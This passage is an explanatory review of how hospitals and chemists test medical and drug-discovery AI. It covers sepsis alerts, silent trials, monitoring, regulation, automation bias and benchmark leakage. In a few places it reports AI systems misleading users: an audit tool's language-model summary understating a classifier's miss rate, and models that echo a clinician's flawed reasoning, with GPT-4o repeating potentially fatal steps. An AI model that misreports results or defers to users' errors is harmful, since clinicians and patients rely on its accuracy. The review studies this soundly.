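After a model goes live, its output can affect the label even if the labelling clinicians never see it. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard research definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but they think the effect was limited because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier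 levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

Hospitals can also use past images to test a model under conditions in which it hasn't yet been used. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes software that alters test images to imitate local differences and measures the effect. For a melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness reduced sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The software uses a language model to summarize its results, and the summary said the classifier would miss every third melanoma under typical clinic lighting. A sensitivity of 0.47 means that it misses more than half, so hospitals should read the figures as well as the summary.

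### How many patients are enough

If 1% of patients have a disease, a hospital needs about 5,000 patients to get 50 true cases. Suppose the model finds all 50. A model that misses 5.8% of cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all 50, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as about 6%. When a model misses none of n cases, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

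| True cases, none missed | Patients needed at 1% prevalence | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 45% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 1% |

The first row matters for smaller groups of patients. If one in ten of the 5,000 patients is from a particular ethnic group, the test will include about five cases from that group. Even if the model catches all five, its true miss rate for that group could be almost half. False alarms are much easier to measure, because the 4,950 healthy patients are enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within about one percentage point.

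With past data, the hospital can save work by including every patient who had the disease over several years and only a random sample of those who didn't. This gives valid estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the analysts then have to calculate the positive predictive value using the real disease rate.

A silent trial doesn't allow this shortcut, and giving all 5,000 patients a definitive test may be too expensive. The hospital can instead test everyone above the threshold and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 500 patients score above it, of whom 45 are ill. The hospital tests 900 of the other 4,500, one in five, and finds one ill patient. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of five missed cases and a sensitivity of 45 out of 50, or 90%. But an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. The number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 28, and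 if it were 28, sensitivity would be only 62%.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the finished model on live patient data but hides its outputs from the staff treating those patients. The trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as test results that arrive too late for the model to use. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive each day.

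Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of Epic's second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They first trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the hospitals stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The trial covered 198,494 encounters. The researchers applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores.

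| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model in the same hospitals, depending on how sepsis was defined. The definition with the highest AUC didn't have the highest positive predictive value, partly because it counted the fewest patients as having sepsis. The researchers checked their computerised labels against only 35 randomly selected patient records. If they drew these from all encounters, about one would have been a sepsis case.

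The overall AUC also overstates the model's performance, for the same reason that pooling two hospitals did in the pneumonia example. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was rare among them. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Across all patients, the balanced threshold would have triggered an alert in 21% of encounters, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. A hospital can learn this from a silent trial, before staff receive any alerts.

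Other hospitals have used silent trials for different tasks. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran the model for six months on 1,052 admissions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a silent run of X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service. The results helped staff choose the settings and prepare the safety documents.

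Such trials vary in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against a diagnosis established at the trial site. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is now writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like the trials to become mandatory.

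A silent trial is hard to run once a system is in use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

### Starting in one place

A silent trial can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. The hospital therefore first shows staff the alerts in one ward or clinic and measures what they do. For sepsis, it could record the time to antibiotics, the number of patients given them unnecessarily and the number of cases without an alert.

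Repeated alerts are often the first practical problem. Using a 12-hour prediction window, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis. In their simulation, silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share of false ones remained high.

Comparing the ward's results with the previous year's can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues discuss a hospital where the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after it introduced alerts from the Epic model. The hospital had identified its sepsis patients from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Adding patients who were likely to survive anyway would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths. If several wards are waiting for the system, a hospital can choose at random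 which ones get it first and compare them with the others over the same months.

### Monitoring after the launch

A model that starts out accurate can become less so, and the outcomes that would prove it may take months to arrive. Changes in the inputs give the quickest warning, so each week the system's owner can compare the patients' ages, the share of missing values and the mix of scanners with those in the silent trial. If more blood counts were missing, for example, the owner would have a reason to check the sepsis model before anyone knew which patients had sepsis.

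The alert rate is almost as quick to check. Suppose a clinic sees 500 patients a week, and 10% of patients triggered alerts in the silent trial. The clinic should then expect about 50 alerts a week. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 30 or above 70, so 10 or 90 alerts would be a reason to investigate. This check would catch the invented model that recognises hospital A by its X-ray machines, because its alerts would stop when the hospital replaced the machines. But a disease outbreak can also change the alert rate. A model can also lose accuracy while its alert rate stays the same, if new false alarms replace the cases it now misses.

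When an outcome takes a long time to observe, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring a related outcome that occurs sooner. If a model predicts survival at 30 days, the hospital can check how well it predicts survival at five days. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUC for every week of their trial and found no decline, though the trial lasted less than six months.

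Once clinicians act on the alerts, patients' outcomes become a misleading measure of the model's accuracy. For example, the model might flag 1,000 of 10,000 patients, including 300 of the 400 who would deteriorate without extra treatment. Treatment prompted by the alerts might then prevent 100 of those 300 from deteriorating.

| | Without treatment prompted by alerts | What the hospital observes |
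|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 100 of 9,000 | 100 of 9,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 67% |

The model hasn't changed, but the 100 patients it helped now count as false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows with simulations that this distortion grows as the alerts become more effective. A hospital that didn't correct for it might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives. The sepsis labels had the opposite bias, since an alert could lead to the orders that made it look correct.

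Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed positive predictive value + (cases prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the example, this is 20% + 100/1,000, or 30%. Nobody can observe the number of prevented cases, so the hospital has to estimate it from the effect of the treatment and the increase in its use. The estimate is wrong if sicker patients were more likely to get the treatment for reasons missing from the record. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

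A more direct solution is to keep hiding the output for a few randomly chosen patients. This gives an unbiased comparison, but Ansari and colleagues warn that it may put those patients at risk once clinicians rely on the system. A hospital could reasonably do this while the benefit is still uncertain, but it would be harder to justify later.

A new version of the model needs its own test, even if the supplier has changed only the random starting values. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes in advance, so that the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one. There is little evidence on how well hospitals manage this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a research review, found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

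### Why incident reports can't give an error rate

Hospitals and manufacturers report some harms from medical devices to regulators, and manufacturers sometimes recall a faulty product. These reports can reveal a serious defect that no single hospital has seen often enough to recognise, but they can't show how often a device is wrong.

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of uses, and incident reports usually give neither number. Suppose regulators receive 20 reports about each of two X-ray programs. If hospitals have used the first on 10,000 patients and the second on a million, the first would appear to have 100 times the error rate of the second. That comparison would hold only if staff reported the same share of errors for both.

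Most errors probably go unreported, because someone has to notice the error, connect it to the software and decide to report it. Confident errors are especially likely to be missed. If a program gives a low score to a patient with early lung cancer, the diagnosis may come a year later in another hospital, where nobody knows about the score. A product with many reports may have more attentive users rather than more errors.

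Counts of product recalls also don't show how often software makes errors. A manufacturer may recall software for a labelling mistake that harmed nobody, while a model that slowly loses accuracy may never be recalled. To measure an error rate, a hospital needs a sample of patients with independent diagnoses, including patients with negative results.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most diagnostic software as high-risk and divides the duties between the developer and the hospital. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also enable the person to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

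Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who may not overrule the software, or has no time to look at the scan, would not qualify. Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU study, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

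The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, so it should apply to most diagnostic software.

In the United States, the FDA's role depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that read X-rays therefore still count as devices. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach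 to some software that gives a single recommendation, if the professional can still review its basis. A nurse with a few minutes to respond to a sepsis alert may struggle to do this, even when the software shows everything that went into the score.

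## How the clinician's check should be arranged

European law relies on a person to notice when diagnostic software is wrong and overrule it. But when researchers have given clinicians advice containing errors, many have followed it. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead clinicians to accept a false alarm or overlook a disease that the software didn't flag. How often this happens depends partly on how the hospital arranges the check.

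### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides a woman's follow-up care. The radiologists saw suggested categories that were presented as coming from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

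| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 cases may have been hard enough to mislead the radiologists anyway.

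In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and produced diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Much of the agreement therefore came from doctors and the assistant making the same mistake independently. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

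Training in the use of AI doesn't prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in gave these physicians an average of 73.3% and the others 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points on each of them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, notes that the trial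 can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group.

Software can also mislead a reader by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers spent less time looking at these cases with AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, and ten readers is a small sample.

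A citation can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

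In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Support was still a useful sign on average, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. A doctor who checks sources will therefore usually be right to trust a supported answer, but will be easier to mislead when such an answer is wrong.

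### How many errors get through

Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If a reader corrects 45.5% of those errors, the rate for very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, about 27 remain. At the inexperienced group's rate of 19.8%, about 40 remain.

The reader can also overturn correct outputs, so the full count is

errors after review = wrong outputs × (1 − share corrected) + right outputs × share overturned

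If the model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reader corrects 23 of them, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reader overturns fewer than 23 of the 950 right outputs, or 2.4%. The very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for 17.7% of mammograms even when the suggestion was right. At that rate, they would add 168 errors to the 27 left uncorrected, for a total of 195, and the hospital would do better to accept the model's 50. This comparison is too harsh on the radiologists, because BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories and choosing the wrong one doesn't always change a patient's care. But a hospital that counts only the errors its readers catch will overestimate the benefit of review.

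The figure of 27 is also uncertain because the experiments contained far more errors than a useful model would make. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases and in half of the Pakistani cases with planted errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 94 radiographers and students in which the AI was wrong on 9 of 21 X-ray examinations. The participants reported trusting the AI less at the end than at the beginning. A clinician whose software is wrong once in 20 cases has less reason to suspect it and may catch a smaller share of its errors.

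Practice could also be safer than the experiments because a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test and look at earlier scans, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone. But errors may be harder to catch in practice, because researchers can plant an error in an easy case, while a model's own errors may fall on cases that people also find hard. The experiments show that clinicians at every level of experience follow wrong advice, but a hospital has to measure how often its own staff do so.

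### Trials in which AI support helped

MASAI, the largest trial of AI-supported reading, randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading by two radiologists. Sánchez, summarising the trial's three published analyses, reports that among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

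The final analysis counted interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one. If the AI had confidently dismissed many cancers and the radiologists had agreed, interval cancers should have increased. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was meaningfully worse on this measure, and found that it was not, but the small difference in favour of AI could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

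The results of MASAI and the eye-tracking study can both be right. In a hypothetical group of 100 women with breast cancer, the AI flags 85. Without AI, radiologists find 63 of those 85 and 11 of the other 15, or 74 in total. With AI, they find 75 of the 85, but they search less carefully when the AI flags nothing and find only 6 of the 15. Their total rises to 81, even though they miss nine of the cancers the AI overlooked, up from four. A better total therefore doesn't prove that radiologists are good at catching the AI's errors.

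The same caution applies to a trial in lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the researchers' own model and once without it. With the model, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, the median time per case fell by 18.3%, and the pathologists agreed with each other more and felt more confident. The higher accuracy is good evidence that the model helped, but the agreement and confidence are weaker evidence because both would also rise if all eight pathologists followed the same wrong suggestion.

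*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for signs of automation bias in ordinary care and found none. The trial compared specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot with notes on other patients. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But a comparison of all notes could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a wrong assessment.

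### When the model does better alone

In some trials, doctors with a language model did worse than the model alone. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

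Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a larger benefit from assistance. They had 101 US physicians write management plans for six cases each, drawn from 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models alone. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left out its useful recommendations. If they had included these, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI.

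Ignoring good advice hurt these physicians' performance more than any effect of bad advice that the trials could detect, so automation bias is only part of the problem. Warning doctors to be sceptical could reduce this bias and still make care worse if they reject more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

The results don't show that a hospital should leave diagnosis to the model, because nobody acted on its answers. Someone had also already collected and written down the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Wu and colleagues found that following the advice directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test the model didn't recommend, and a clinician who checks only what is on the screen can't catch omissions.

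### Protection or false reassurance?

The argument for human review is that clinicians have information and common sense that the software lacks. A radiographer would not accept a tuberculosis score for an X-ray of a knee. A ward doctor may know that a patient's fever began after a transfusion, even if the record doesn't mention it. Except for the simulated consultations, the successful trials above left the final decision on real scans or tissue to a clinician, so their results are evidence for clinicians and software working together, not for the software alone.

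The argument against relying on review is that it works worst for confident errors. A knee X-ray is an obvious mistake, but a plausible wrong answer gives the reader no reason to look again. Wu and colleagues note that a more accurate model can make this worse, because people stop expecting errors. Individual clinicians also can't detect some failures. Staff who saw the Epic sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time couldn't have known from them that it missed two-thirds of cases. Managers who assume that the doctor will catch mistakes may skip the local tests that would have revealed such a failure.

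Both arguments are sound, but they concern different errors. Review is a good defence against outputs that contradict something the clinician can see or already knows. The evidence doesn't support relying on it to catch plausible errors, unless the hospital has measured how many of those its staff catch. In the abstention experiment, even withholding the AI's advice didn't fully restore clinicians' judgement.

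### Judging before seeing the output

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgement in every case before seeing the model's output. This lets them notice when the model disagrees with them, because a clinician who sees the output first may never form a separate opinion.

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output at best reduces how often its errors mislead them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first and still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the model was wrong. In Rainey and colleagues' study, participants also read the X-rays first, and the AI's feedback still didn't help when it was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the output from the start, so neither measured how much the order matters.

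The order of answering can also bias a language model. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. They told each model to do its own analysis, but also showed it a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. This lowered the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. The best versions were almost unaffected.

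A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may get back her own opinion and mistake it for confirmation. She should write her diagnosis where the model can't see it, give the model only the facts of the case, and then compare the two answers. If she has already shared her opinion, telling the model that she is unsure helps. In Lopez and colleagues' tests with three models, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning.

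### Showing confidence, explanations and warnings

Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that software could show users how confident it is. This may help with borderline cases if the scores are calibrated, but it can't help with a confident error, because the displayed score would be high. Rainey and colleagues showed participants a heat map and a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. This feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed disease.

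Explanations can also fail to protect clinicians from an AI's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested explanations on hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, in nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The explanations did not prevent this harm, although a good one should have shown that the model was using the wrong evidence.

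How easily the clinician can check the output may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped more with images than with written cases. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it gives hospitals a reason to prefer software that points to a finding over software that only names a disease.

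A warning about a particular case has shown more promise. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI use. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, which were then averaged. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

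The trial introduced the benchmark figure and the lights together, so its results can't show the effect of either one alone. The lights may also work better for planted errors than for natural ones. An error that a researcher inserts into one model's answer is probably easy for three other models to detect. But Wind and colleagues found in their radiology test that models share many of their natural mistakes, so a physician could see a green light beside a wrong answer.

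### A second reader and enough time

A second reader helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that a hospital test its clinicians and the model separately on the same cases before introducing the model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. The example has about twice that many because some cases are hard for both the clinician and the model.

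The hospital then sends every disagreement to a second clinician, who should read the case without knowing the AI's answer or the first clinician's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A second clinician who sees the first one's reading is therefore not independent.

In the example, the second clinician would read the 140 cases where the first clinician and the model disagreed. If she got a quarter of them wrong, 35 errors would remain. The 15 cases where the first clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer would also remain, however good she was, because she wouldn't see them. The total of 50 errors is better than 95 for the first clinician alone or 75 for the model alone. But disagreements tend to be difficult cases. If she got half of them wrong, the total would be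 85, and the hospital would do better to follow the model.

All of this takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. MASAI and the lung pathology trial both reported faster work, but the simulated consultations took 10.7% longer with AI, and recording a separate judgement first would add more. None of these trials varied the time allowed per case, so they don't show how much a reader needs. Time alone is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed the planted errors. A hospital should at least measure how long its readers take with the new system before it cuts staff based on expected savings.

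### Testing readers with known errors

The most direct way to find out whether staff catch the model's errors is to test them with known ones. A hospital can take past cases in which the model was wrong and the diagnosis is now certain, mix them into a reader's normal work, and count how many errors the reader corrects. Staff should know that such tests take place but not which cases are tests, and the software must keep the test reports out of patients' records.

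If a reader corrects 18 of 40 errors, or 45%, the true rate could be from about 30% to 60%. A reader who sees 50 cases a day, with one test case in every hundred, would need 80 working days to reach 40 test cases. More frequent tests would be quicker, but they could make readers more suspicious than usual, as in the experiments. The hospital can pool the results of several readers to judge the arrangement as a whole. The hospital should also include past cases in which the model was right, to see how often staff overturn correct answers.

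Showing that a clinician and a model make independent errors takes more cases than most hospitals could label. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and requiring enough cases to be sure they don't. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass this test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000. A smaller audit can still reveal a large overlap in errors, or a type of case in which the clinicians and the model often fail together.

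### Losing the skill to check

Human review also depends on clinicians staying able to work without the software. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. The researchers compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with procedures done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

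Chance would not easily explain the drop, which remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. But the researchers did not assign the software at random, so the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods, especially if staff chose which colonoscopies to do with the software once they had it. Seasonal differences or a heavier workload could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts, and the study doesn't show whether the endoscopists had lost skill or were paying less attention.

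Even if the drop is real, the software could still do more good than harm. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, similar software raised the detection rate by a factor of about 1.3. The same increase at the Polish centres would give a detection rate of about 37% with the software, compared with 22.4% without it. The centres would find adenomas in more patients than before as long as they used the software in at least 41% of colonoscopies. This estimate combines two different studies, and most of the extra adenomas in the trial were small.

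The loss would matter most when the software fails or misses something, because the endoscopist is then the only safeguard. A centre can check for the loss by doing some colonoscopies without the software throughout the year and comparing the detection rate with the rate before it adopted the software. Sánchez proposes such audits as an idea that still needs testing. If the rate falls, regular practice without the software is an obvious remedy to try, though the Polish study doesn't show whether it would restore the lost performance.

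## Checking a predicted drug candidate before it is made

A prediction about a drug candidate doesn't put anyone at immediate risk, so chemists have more time to check it than a doctor has to check an urgent scan. Making and testing a new molecule can take weeks, so it makes sense to start with checks that need only a computer and an expert's time.

The right checks depend on what the model predicts. Many models predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind to a protein involved in a disease. Others predict the protein's shape or the ligand's pose, which is its position and orientation in the protein's binding pocket. Docking programs predict a pose by fitting the ligand into a known protein structure and scoring the fit with approximate physics. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, predict the combined structure of the protein and ligand from the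 protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Other models predict what the body would do with a drug and whether the drug would be toxic, which are together called its ADMET properties (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity).

### Why the top of a ranking disappoints

In virtual screening, chemists look only at the top of a very long list. A molecule can get there because it is good or because the model overestimated it, so the top contains more than its share of overestimates. If the true values and the errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

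expected true value = prediction × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true values, E is the variance of the errors, and zero is the library average. If the two variances are equal, half of any predicted advantage is error, on average. A molecule predicted to be 4 standard deviations above average will, on average, be 2 above. That is still better than about 98% of the library, so the ranking is useful even though the predicted values are too high.

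Good training partly corrects the tendency for top predictions to be too high. A model that minimises squared error keeps its predictions near the average when the evidence is weak, so its top predictions are not necessarily too high for molecules like those in its training set. The correction fails for unfamiliar molecules, because the errors are larger than would be expected from the training data. In a hypothetical library of a million molecules, 1% are unfamiliar. The true values have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar molecules and 3 for the unfamiliar ones.

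| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Predicted value of 5 or more | about 200 | about 570 |
| Average true value when the prediction is 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The unfamiliar 1% supplies about three-quarters of the top candidates, and most of these are little better than average.

A second prediction helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Averaging two equally good predictions halves the error variance, so a molecule with an average prediction of 4 would have an expected true value of 2.7, instead of 2 with one prediction. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) looked for a useful second prediction for molecules from three earlier docking searches. Chemists had tested 500 to 1,500 molecules in each search and found many false positives. AlphaFold 3's confidence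 in its poses separated the real ligands from the high-scoring false positives less well than either the docking scores or Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength did. The researchers still suggest combining docking with co-folding, because each gave some information the other didn't.

### Leakage between training and test molecules

Chemists need to know how large a model's errors are to judge how far its ranking exaggerates, but published test results often understate those errors. Developers usually train models that predict binding strength on PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on a smaller collection called CASF. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* that 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in PDBbind, with a similar protein, a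 similar ligand in a similar position and nearly the same binding strength.

A program that does no learning demonstrated the effect. For each test complex, it looks up the five most similar training complexes and averages their binding strengths. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measurements, which is competitive with some published neural networks. Comparing only the ligands gave 0.707, even though that method would predict the same binding strength for a ligand whatever the protein.

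The researchers then removed the matching complexes and many near-duplicates from the training data, and called the result PDBbind CleanSplit. The look-up program's correlation fell to 0.653. Pafnucy, a neural network that had done very well on CASF, dropped almost to the level of the look-up programs after retraining on the cleaned data. Another network, GenScore, lost much less, so leakage doesn't explain every good result. The researchers' own model, GEMS, stayed accurate after training on the cleaned data but failed without the protein information, which suggests that it uses that information.

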